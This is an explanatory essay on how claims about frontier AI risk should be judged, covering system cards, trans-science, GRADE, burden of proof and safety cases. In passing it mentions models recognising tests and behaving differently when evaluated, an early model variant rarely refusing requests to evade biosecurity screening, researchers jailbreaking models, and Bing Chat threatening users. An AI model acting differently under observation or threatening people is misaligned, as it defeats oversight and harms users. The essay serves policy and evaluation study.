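# Standards of evidence and expertise for judging claims about frontier AI

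## The claims at issue and why they are hard to review

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A handful of companies build these models and publish claims about what each new one can do and how dangerous it is. Governments, customers and other researchers have to decide how much of this to believe. Standards of evidence and expertise are the rules for that decision. People still argue over what those rules should be in AI, which has had less time to work them out than medicine and engineering.

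In late 2026, for example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judged that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 stayed below CB-2, its second danger threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Part of the evidence was an exercise in which people worked through scientific scenarios with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results and agrees with Anthropic's verdict, but he asks what higher number would have reversed it and calls the weighing of such results a matter of "vibes". He rejects another of Anthropic's verdicts, that the model falls short of a threshold for AI research and development. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had just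 estimated that AI was speeding up such work inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, though that figure was for a different, internal model.

Who may judge a claim like this: the company, biologists, METR, or anyone who reads closely? What evidence should count, given that this verdict relied partly on graders' guesses about how long the work would otherwise take? What procedure should the judges follow when the same company sets the threshold and announces the result?

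### System cards and risk reports

Claims of this sort mostly reach the public in two kinds of document. One is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, covers tests on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment (a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions). Small details in a card can matter a lot. Six days after publishing this one, Anthropic corrected it to say that one test had no limit on tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), rather than a limit of one million. Anyone who had compared the model's score on that test with another model's in the meantime was relying on the wrong test conditions.

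A risk report is a developer's written argument about the level of risk from its models, and it covers more than one release. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also covers unreleased models. Its argument on misalignment rests on eight numbered claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and ends with an overall judgement of the risk. The report also lists limitations, including that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Since its previous risk report, Anthropic had also revised two thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. To tell whether models are getting closer to a threshold, a reader therefore has to check whether the threshold itself has changed.

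### Four kinds of claim

It helps to sort the claims in these documents by what it would take to prove them.

The easiest claim to prove is that a model *can* do something, since one good demonstration is strong evidence. OpenAI makes such claims about a model for biology and drug development in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model succeeded on 37.7% of genomics tasks in a single attempt, against 16.7% for its predecessor. Reviewers still need to check the test conditions. OpenAI ran the genomics test in a different configuration from the one customers use. On the same day, it lowered another model's score on an outside biology test from 61.6% to 59.2% because that model had been able to search the web and the models in the comparison had not.

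It is much harder to show that a model *cannot* do something. When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out (a task called elicitation). OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-6 "High" for biological and chemical risk, one level below "Critical", and so in effect claimed that the model cannot do what would make it Critical. On one of its tests, whether the model reached the indicative threshold for High, 80%, depended on the scoring rule. The model refused 9.4% of the questions, which were about dangerous biology. It scored 78.3% without credit for refusals and 85.0% when OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, reasoning that safety training may hide what a model knows. OpenAI used the higher figure, which seems the right choice for a safety test, but a developer that chose the other rule would have reported a score below the threshold.

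Developers also claim that a *safeguard works*. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the biosecurity group tested some of these claims before OpenAI released the model. With OpenAI's classifiers (separate filters that screen for dangerous biology) switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test on evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the claim was true of the whole system but, at first, false of one of its layers. Claims about safeguards can also go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), which follows models after release, found that the share of harmless biology questions one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. A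 developer may also sell one model at two levels of protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model under two names, and only Fable has the extra safeguards for general use.

Finally, a developer may claim that the *remaining risk is acceptable*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 puts the model's alignment risk at "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Some of these claims rest on comparison with an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 starts from the company's verdict on Fable 5 and adds that the new model has no new worrying properties. If the earlier verdict was wrong, the new one may well be wrong too. Claims about remaining risk also depend on all the other kinds of claim, because a hidden ability or a weak safeguard would raise that risk. They also include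 a choice about how much risk other people should bear. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce, finds no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

### Regulatory science and trans-science

Other fields had to act on incomplete science long before AI did, and two ideas from that experience are useful here.

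In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, studied the scientists who advise American regulators. She wrote about *regulatory science*, meaning research and expert judgement produced to support an official decision. It works differently from university research. A regulator has a deadline and often can't wait for more experiments. Much of the data comes from the company whose product is under review and may never appear in a journal. Courts and legislators review the results, as do other scientists. A system card resembles regulatory science in most of these ways, but often no regulator has the job of accepting or rejecting it.

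In *Science and trans-science*, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) used the term *trans-scientific* for questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science can't answer. His best-known example is the effect of low-dose radiation on mice. Experiments at high doses showed that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirem, about the yearly dose that standard-setting bodies accepted at the time, should raise the rate by half a per cent (0.15 divided by 30). Confirming this directly would take about 8 billion mice at 95% confidence, and 195 million even at 60%. More generally, no finite experiment can prove that something is totally harmless.

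Weinberg's other main example is the catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers put its probability at about one in ten million per reactor per year. At that rate, 1,000 reactors would have to run for 10,000 years to produce one expected accident, so engineers calculated the probability from the known failure rates of parts and a tree of possible accidents instead of observing it. Weinberg objected that nobody can prove the tree includes every possible accident. Anthropic's risk report is open to a similar objection, because its seventh claim is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong.

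Weinberg used the term "trans-science" broadly, to cover questions that cost too much to answer, questions about subjects as variable as human behaviour, and questions of value. A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, proposed a further distinction between what science can never answer and what it can't answer yet. This matters for AI because better methods might one day settle whether a model is hiding an ability, it seems, but how much risk is acceptable will remain a value judgement however good the tests become.

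Weinberg thought the type of question should determine how it is settled. Scientists should settle the scientific part by criticising each other's work in the usual way. He favoured formal hearings, in which opposing experts face questions, for the trans-scientific part, and he left conflicts of value to politics. He thought scientists had a particular duty to say where the science stops, but were bad at it. He complained that neither side in the dispute over low-level radiation would admit that the question had no scientific answer.

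### How review works in a settled field

Reviewers of a new drug agree in advance on the method, a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the drug. They also know the base rate, which is roughly how often patients recover without it. Where the data are open, a second team can redo the analysis and look for mistakes. Reviewers may still disagree, but usually about something specific that more data could resolve.

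Reviewers of frontier AI can't assume any of this. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also compare AI with medicine. They accept a wider range of evidence, including simulations and the history of other technologies, because AI has no rigorous science of evaluation yet. Bengio and colleagues compare AI with mature safety-critical industries, where a system often has to meet a numerical reliability target. Nobody can currently give a robust numerical estimate of the chance that a frontier model will do a particular harm. Five features of the field make this hard to fix.

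**Models change within months.** Anthropic published the card for Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, for Sonnet 5 on 30 June, for Opus 5 on 24 July, and for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after first getting access, and OpenAI released the model four days later. Journal review rarely comes close to that speed, and major legislation typically takes years.

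**Key evidence is private.** Developers know what data they trained on, what went wrong during development and how their models did on internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves. They also have internal models more capable than any the public can use. Outsiders can't build their own copies to study, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up, adds that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share.

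**There is little accident history.** Bengio and colleagues do find robust evidence on harms from AI-generated media, but for the risks that might come with more capable models, they have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Weinberg's reactor engineers at least had failure statistics for the parts.

**A model may recognise that it is being tested.** Specialists call this evaluation awareness, and a model that has it may behave differently in a test than in use. It may be growing, since OpenAI reports more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, in passages of its card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

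**Most people with hands-on knowledge work for the developers.** Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up. Excluding everyone with a stake in the result would rule out many of the people who have trained a frontier model.

### The evidence dilemma

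Governments have to make decisions about AI anyway. Bengio and colleagues call their predicament the *evidence dilemma*. Models improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules. If it waits for conclusive evidence, it may leave society exposed to serious damage. Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to information that only developers have, so better science alone would not fully resolve it.

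The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI repeated the idea in its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026. In its version of the dilemma, governing AI well takes scientific evidence, but the chance to use that evidence may have passed by the time it becomes clear. This version emphasizes the risk of waiting and leaves out the risk of acting too early. The panel also calls the dilemma serious but not insurmountable. The two statements are not independent confirmation of each other, since Yoshua Bengio chaired the earlier report and co-chairs the panel.

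Recognising the dilemma doesn't tell anyone how good the evidence has to be, or who should decide that it is good enough. There are four main views on this:

- Some people would hold AI claims to the ordinary standards of science, so that a claim counts for little until others can examine the methods and data and repeat the result.
- Others would place the burden of proof (the rule that says which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive) on the developer, who would have to show that a model is safe before training or releasing it.
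- Others would rely on outside evaluators who have access to the company's systems and records, and who can run their own tests.
- Others would ask large panels of independent scientists to assess all the available evidence and report on where they agree, where they disagree and how confident they are.

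## The case for holding AI claims to the ordinary standards of science

Scientists normally believe a result when the researchers have published their methods, others have reproduced it, referees have looked for mistakes, and a comparison group shows what would have happened anyway. Some people want claims about frontier AI to pass the same checks before anyone relies on them. They don't accept that AI is too new or changing too fast for this. If anything, they think AI needs the checks more than other fields do, because even experts' intuitions about it are unreliable.

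A trial from the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), supports them on that last point. It measured whether AI helps novices with the laboratory steps for producing a virus. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the novices would complete the core steps using the internet alone, and 27% if they also had AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The trial was too small to rule out that AI doubles a novice's chances, but a government that had planned around the forecast would have expected about five times as many AI-assisted novices to succeed as did. Policy built on guesses like these will probably restrict something harmless or guard against the wrong danger.

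### Evidence-based AI policy

Twenty academics, most of them computer scientists, argued for a version of this view in the journal *Science* in July 2025. They wanted AI policy to be guided by evidence and to help produce it faster. The first difficulty they faced was that fields disagree about what counts as evidence. In health policy it generally means randomised trials or observational data, while economists also accept theoretical models, and AI policy has no settled rule.

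The group named two necessary tasks. *Evidence certification* means deciding whether a piece of evidence is credible, and *evidence synthesis* means reviewing many findings together, including ones that conflict. Medicine has institutions for both, and the group called both "nascent" in AI. Their most promising example was an earlier edition of the international safety report that Yoshua Bengio chairs. Its 96 experts certified sources using their own judgement as well as peer review, looking for original and influential work that was open about its methods, limitations and opposing views. Influence seems a poor guide to credibility, since people can cite a mistaken paper as often as a sound one.

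The group also asked policymakers to focus on *marginal risk*, the risk an AI model adds to what people could already do without it, for instance with a search engine. In the 2025 trial, 69% of the novices with AI managed to grow human cells through three rounds of culture, but so did 55% of those without it, so the first figure alone would overstate what AI added. The choice of baseline also matters, because if reviewers compare each new model only with the one before, every increase in risk can look small while the total grows. Comparing each model with what people could do before AI avoids this.

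Much of the *Science* article consists of proposals for getting better evidence:

- Governments should encourage developers to test models before release and to bring in outsiders. Everyone involved should publish the conditions, including who paid the testers, how much time and access they had, whether they could report bad results, and how the developer used what they found.
- Developers should tell the public more about their safety practices, as well as telling governments, because journalists and academics are often the people who spot harm.
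- Governments should monitor harm after release. The US cybersecurity agency already runs a database of incidents that could serve as a model, but nobody has yet defined precisely what counts as an AI incident or who must report it.
- Researchers who test models in good faith should have legal protection. They often have to jailbreak a model (trick it past its safeguards), which breaks the usual terms of service and can get them banned or sued. In 2024, 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for such a safe harbour.
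- Governments should favour protective measures that already have good evidence behind them. Controls on companies that sell biological materials, for example, would reduce the danger of biological weapons even if AI turned out to add nothing to it.
- Governments should help scientists to work out where they agree, including on what nobody knows yet.

The academics also recommended *if-then protocols*, which fix in advance what a government will do if certain evidence appears. People who disagree about whether or when a danger will arrive can still agree on how to respond to it. This is probably the academics' best defence against the charge that asking for evidence means delaying action. They took the charge seriously. Tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to hold off regulation, and fossil fuel companies misled the public about harms that their own reports predicted. Stephen Casper,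 an AI researcher, and his colleagues go much further, arguing that too high a standard of evidence leads regulators to neglect some risks altogether.

### Reproducible safety claims

In May 2026, four computer scientists at Oxford made a more specific proposal. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, already asks authors to fill in a checklist about code and data. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the conference require more than this from papers that call a frontier model safe enough, below a danger threshold or ready for release. Papers that report a test score without drawing such a conclusion would generally be exempt.

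They complain that the most important claims are the hardest to check, which they call an *evidential inversion*. Anyone can rerun a standard image-recognition test, but the claim that a model gives no serious help with weapons often comes as a paragraph of prose with no test protocol. They cite a 2025 index that gave AI developers an average of 40 out of 100 for transparency. However, the ranking of claims from checkable to uncheckable is largely their own judgement, and they don't count how many papers fall into each group.

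They list five principal types of claim and the *artefacts* (the materials behind a result) that a reviewer would need for each:

| Type of claim | Example | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The model refuses 94% of harmful requests on a public test | The requests, the model version, the scoring rules and the judging procedure |
| Effect of safety training | Training on human feedback cuts toxic output by 80% | The training settings, the model that scored answers during training, the original model and the test procedure |
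| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no help with weapons above a threshold | The test protocol, what the test covered, and the threshold with the reason for it |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak attempts | The attempts, the written principles used in training, the scoring rules and the model version |
| Overall risk summary | The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | The scope, the methods, the scoring criteria and the graders' qualifications |

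Vishwarupe and colleagues would demand that a red-team summary include a threshold with a stated reason. Zvi Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's verdict on biological weapons lacked one.

Authors would have to list every safety claim in the paper and say which version of the model they tested, in what setting and with which safeguards running. They would also have to say what remains uncertain, such as whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

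Some of the artefacts are dangerous in themselves. A list of questions that probes a model's knowledge of biological weapons could help someone to build one. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore propose three levels of disclosure:

- *Public* disclosure is the default, and anyone can rerun the test.
- *Controlled* disclosure applies when publication would create a material risk. A confidential panel of five to seven people examines the artefacts and publishes a short statement on whether they support the claim. Panel members would have to stand aside if, for example, they had written a paper with the authors in the past five years.
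- *Restricted* disclosure applies when even a confidential panel can't see the material. The authors may still mention the result as context, but they may not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

An invented example shows what a panel might tell readers that a paper's headline claim would not. A developer claims in a paper that its model stays below a weapons threshold on 2,400 secret prompts. The panel agrees, but adds that the AI judge that scored the answers disagreed with human graders on about 8% of a sample. It also points out that the model was never tested with extra tools, and that no one checked whether it behaved differently because it knew it was in a test.

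Under the rule for restricted material, a developer could still release a model while keeping its evidence secret, but it could not cite a NeurIPS paper as proof that the model was safe.

### The peer review of DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model for mathematics, coding and similar problems, in January 2025, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper about it on 17 September. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review.

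In response to the referees' comments, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human. It also added information about safety and technical details, including the kinds of data the model was trained on. The published supplement to the DeepSeek-AI Team's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) contains a safety report with results on six public tests, in several languages and under jailbreak attempts.

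The supplement also gives the cost of training R1 as $294,000. Readers can check the calculation, which multiplies 147,000 hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure is misleading on its own because it leaves out the roughly $6 million that DeepSeek had spent on the base model R1 was built on.

DeepSeek also explained how it had tried to keep test questions out of the training data, since a model that has seen the answers will score too well. It deleted any text that shared ten consecutive words with a test question or solution, which removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. It admitted that this method misses paraphrases, so scores on tests published before 2024 may be too high. Such an admission is very useful to readers, and companies have little commercial reason to volunteer it.

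The most contentious exchange was about copying. Press reports had suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples from those models, but conceded that its base model had read web pages containing OpenAI answers. The referees couldn't verify this account because DeepSeek did not publish the training data. One of them, Lewis Tunstall of the AI platform Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure. He was persuaded mostly because other laboratories had tried DeepSeek's recipe and found that it probably worked well enough without copying. Replication provided better evidence here than the referees' questions, and it was possible because DeepSeek had published its method and let anyone download the model.

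Peer review left other questions open. Subbarao Kambhampati, another referee, praised DeepSeek for its openness. But he told Science News, in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, that nobody knows whether the reasoning R1 writes out reflects how it reaches an answer, because DeepSeek rewarded it mainly for correct final answers. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by a critic who works on AI governance, calls for mandatory documentation of training data and independent audits in addition to peer review.

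### How GRADE rates evidence

Peer review gives a verdict on one paper. Medicine also has a procedure for deciding how much confidence a whole body of evidence deserves. It is called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), and the World Health Organization is among the bodies that use it. It works as follows:

1. Reviewers state the question exactly: which people, which treatment, compared with what, and which outcomes. They then rate the evidence separately for each important outcome.
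2. They give the evidence a starting level. Randomised trials start at "high" and observational studies usually start at "low". The other two levels are "moderate" and "very low".
3. They lower the rating for any of five problems: flaws in how researchers ran the studies (risk of bias), results that conflict (inconsistency), studies of different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question (indirectness), too little data to pin down the effect (imprecision), and signs that unwelcome results never appeared (publication bias). A serious problem costs one level and a very serious one costs two.
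4. They may raise the rating, mostly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden it.
5. The final level expresses how confident they are that the true effect is close to the estimate.
6. They decide separately what to recommend, weighing benefits, harms, costs and what patients value.

Rating the evidence separately from the recommendation means that weak evidence can still lead to a strong recommendation. Doctors may strongly recommend a treatment on poor evidence when the patient would otherwise probably die. People who want ordinary scientific standards for AI can therefore rate the evidence for a danger "low" and still support strong precautions.

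### Applying GRADE to a laboratory trial

The trial by Hong and colleagues is a good test of how the ordinary standards of science would work for AI. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, so the difference between the groups is a measure of marginal risk. Over eight weeks the participants attempted five tasks, and their only training was in safety and a short course on using AI. The core sequence was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy.

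Suppose first that the question is whether the AI models of mid-2025 helped novices like these to complete the core sequence. The evidence starts at "high" because the trial was randomised. Reviewers would find little risk of bias. Hong and colleagues registered their plan in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI. Participants knew which group they were in, and 25 of them dropped out or missed too many sessions, but the investigators counted them as failures in both groups. The investigators also relaxed the criterion for producing the virus after the study ended, but before they learned who was in which group. With a single trial, reviewers can't say much about inconsistency or publication bias.

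Imprecision is a much bigger problem. Only nine people completed the sequence, four with AI and five without. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half, so "no significant difference" here doesn't establish whether AI helped, hindered or had no effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Reviewers would probably take off two levels for imprecision, which leaves a rating of "low".

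The investigators later added an analysis that pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but the interval also includes no benefit. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. A developer could quote the trial's main result and a worried biologist could quote the intermediate steps, and both would be accurate. A GRADE rating for each outcome would at least make them show how strong the evidence is for the result they chose.

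The evidence is much more indirect on a question a government faces in late 2026, which is whether current models help a determined person make a dangerous virus.

- The models are old. Participants used systems such as Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and developers have released much stronger ones since.
- The users were beginners at using AI as well as at biology. Of those with AI, 40% never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.
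- The work was easier than the real thing in some ways. The laboratory came fully equipped, and nobody had to obtain materials or join the separate tasks into one project.

The trial seems to understate what AI can now add, because the models were older and the users inexperienced, and to overstate how many people could succeed overall, because the laboratory was ready-made. Reviewers would have to lower the rating by at least one more level, to "very low". Although Hong and colleagues ran the trial well, a government can't learn much from it about whether current models are dangerous, and the researchers warn against using it to estimate the worst case.

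A bigger trial would fix the imprecision, but the investigators could do little about the age of the models. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models while the trial was running, and Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. The control group's results should stay useful longer, because they describe what novices can do without AI, and later studies will need that baseline too.

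### Slow journals and withheld models

Journals are slower still. By the time *Nature* published the R1 paper, the model had been public for about eight months and people had downloaded it 10.9 million times. If the referees had found something dangerous, it would have been far too late to stop the model from spreading.

Defenders of ordinary standards can reply that most of what they want doesn't depend on journals. Laboratories had tried to replicate R1's training method before the *Nature* paper came out, because DeepSeek had posted an early version in January. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose starting with a checklist that takes minutes for most papers and perhaps several hours for one with many safety claims. Under the *Science* group's if-then protocols, the slow argument about what to do happens before the evidence arrives. These replies work well for anything a company can write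 down or publish, but less well for human trials, which take months even if everyone is willing to hurry.

The other main objection is that outsiders can't replicate a test on a model they can't use. Open publication worked for R1 because anyone could download it, but the most capable American models are usually available only through their developers' services, and some aren't available at all. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose to solve this with the confidential panel, which would have access to the tested version of the model, the prompts and the scores. That might work technically, but their pilot would handle at most five papers per conference cycle. Anthropic alone published almost that many system cards over one summer, each with many safety claims.

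Companies are also not obliged to submit papers for peer review. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that developers want the prestige of peer review and that regulators trust reviewed findings more. This is probably true of research papers, but it is less convincing for decisions to release models, which developers already announce in system cards that no journal or conference has reviewed. Voluntary disclosure can also be incomplete. In their own example, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies published evaluations, but key parts of the risk assessment remained redacted.

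Making companies narrow their claims doesn't settle the harder question of whether they may release a model. Suppose a developer can't show its evidence to anyone, and so may not claim that its model is below a danger threshold, and its critics can't show that the model is above the threshold either. A scientist can leave both claims unproven and wait for a better study, but a government can't, because the developer will release the model unless somebody stops it. Scientific standards can settle how much to believe each claim, but somebody still has to decide which side bears the burden of proof.

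## The case for making developers prove that a model is safe

Suppose a government had to decide whether a developer could release a model, and its only evidence was the 2025 virus trial. The trial doesn't show that AI helped, but it also doesn't rule out that AI helped a great deal. The developer could therefore release the model if critics had to prove it dangerous, but would have to wait if the developer had to prove it safe.

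People who would put the burden on developers argue that a lack of known harm is evidence of safety only if somebody looked for harm in a way that would probably have found it. The developer is the obvious choice to look, since it built the system, holds most of the data and can investigate more cheaply than anyone else. If the government had to prove danger, a company could win its case by running few tests. The developer also earns the revenue from a release, while other people would suffer much of the harm. And an unnecessary delay is easier to correct than a premature release, because a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

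Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two parts. Whoever has the burden of production must put forward evidence, and whoever has the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence fails to convince. Many people who want more from AI developers are asking them to bear only the burden of production.

### The SB 1047 veto and the demand for evidence

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill covering the most expensive AI models, roughly those that cost over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them,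 and wrote that California's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him in an open letter that there was little scientific evidence of such harm from advanced models.

The policy adviser Jacob Helberg said that there was no "massive evidence" of AI discrimination. Seventeen researchers, several of whom later signed the *Science* article on evidence-based policy, wanted governments to have strong evidence of a risk before committing heavily to a policy against it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote both statements and several like them in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. In the book *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call estimates of the probability of disaster from human-level AI meaningless, because there are no past data to check them against.

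Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence. They object to waiting for it before passing the rules that would produce it. (Newsom was closer to them than the quotation suggests, since he also wrote that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.) They think a government that relies on the existing evidence will neglect some problems, because of six biases in how people produce it:

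- Companies disclose selectively. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong.
- Some harms are hard to measure. It is fairly easy to train a model not to insult a group of people, but subtler prejudice remains in the way it describes them.
- A harm without precedent leaves no data until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes led engineers to neglect warnings.
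- AI researchers come from a narrow part of the world's population and may overlook problems elsewhere, such as discrimination by caste in India.
- The field prizes performance. When Birhane and colleagues coded the values in 100 influential machine learning papers, performance far outweighed users' rights and ethical principles.
- AI companies fund or employ many of the people who study AI.

The lack of evidence for a particular harm is a poor reason to dismiss it if hardly anyone had the means or the motive to look. This does not prove that AI is more dangerous than the published evidence suggests.

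Besides tobacco and fossil fuels, Casper and colleagues cite the disputes over acid rain and the ozone layer as precedents. They print three quotations and invite the reader to guess which one is about AI. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence, Fred Singer wrote in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action, and the third is from the Lofgren letter. The quotations are similar, but the same argument can be bad in one case and good in another. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so the doctor was asking for evidence that largely existed. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI and mass casualties. The ozone layer seems a better precedent, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it, and their prediction led people to look for it.

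Casper and colleagues make a fairly modest proposal. They distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from *process* rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They concede that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a good reason to adopt process rules promptly, since these cost less and help to reduce that ignorance.

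They list 15 goals for such rules. Among other things, developers would have to register frontier models with the government, assess the risks, get an independent assessment, and report serious incidents. The public would see redacted documents, and the authorities would see complete ones. Courts could compare a company's documents with those of its competitors. This is meant to counter the incentive to leave dangers unrecorded, since lawyers often advise companies not to write them down in case the documents turn up in a lawsuit. By their count, the EU fully met nine of the 15 goals in February 2025, and the United States met one.

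When critics object that this approach would be too burdensome, its proponents reply that the leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding parts. California has since adopted some of the approach in the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025. The Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how the company complies. But the Act's requirements are burdens of production, which a developer can meet in full without convincing anyone that its model is safe.

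### What drug companies have to prove

In the United States, a drug company must convince a regulator that a new drug is safe before selling it. A 1938 law made companies submit safety tests to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but a drug could go on sale automatically if the agency didn't object in time. Congress changed this in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Since then, a company has needed the FDA's explicit approval and has also had to show that the drug works, with "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts.

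The FDA's regulations explain what makes a study adequate and well controlled:

- The study has a clear objective and a written plan for analysing the results.
- A control group allows a valid comparison, for example with a placebo or an existing treatment.
- The investigators make sure that the patients have the disease in question, and they assign them to groups in a way that avoids bias, usually by chance.
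- Patients, observers and analysts can't easily sway the result, often because they don't know who received the drug.
- The measures of success are well defined and reliable.

The FDA long interpreted the law as requiring at least two such studies, though since 1997 it has been able to accept one with confirmatory evidence. When the agency applied the new rule to some 3,400 products already on the market, it found that about three in ten lacked adequate evidence that they worked.

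However, the "substantial evidence" rule is about whether a drug works. For safety, the law requires adequate tests by all reasonably applicable methods, and the FDA weighs the risks it finds against the benefits. The FDA could not realistically require proof that a drug is harmless, because trials can miss rare side effects. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence (the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of patients). This is one reason the FDA keeps collecting reports of harm after approval.

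AI lacks much of what makes this system work. The FDA approves a drug for a specific use in specific patients, while people use a frontier model for almost anything. Developers also update their models and users connect them to new tools, whereas an approved pill stays the same. A drug trial can count deaths or recoveries, but AI testers are not allowed to have volunteers try to start an epidemic, so they have to rely on safer substitutes for that harm. There is also no AI equivalent of the FDA, and OpenAI has not asked for one. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, the company said in September 2026 that the international standards it was proposing would not automatically create licensing or mandatory reviews before release.

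The drug system's rules for human trials might transfer to AI more easily. The 1962 amendments also gave the FDA control over these trials, so a company has to present some evidence of safety before it may gather more by testing a drug on people. A regulator could similarly divide AI training into stages and require the developer to present new evidence before each one.

### How a safety case works

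Some industries, such as nuclear power, can't test safety measures by causing the accidents they want to prevent, so they write safety cases instead. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and other industries followed, including offshore oil and gas. Regulators in these industries usually set a goal and leave the company to argue that it has met it, which suits a technology too new to have detailed standards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends the method to AI developers, on the principle that they should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

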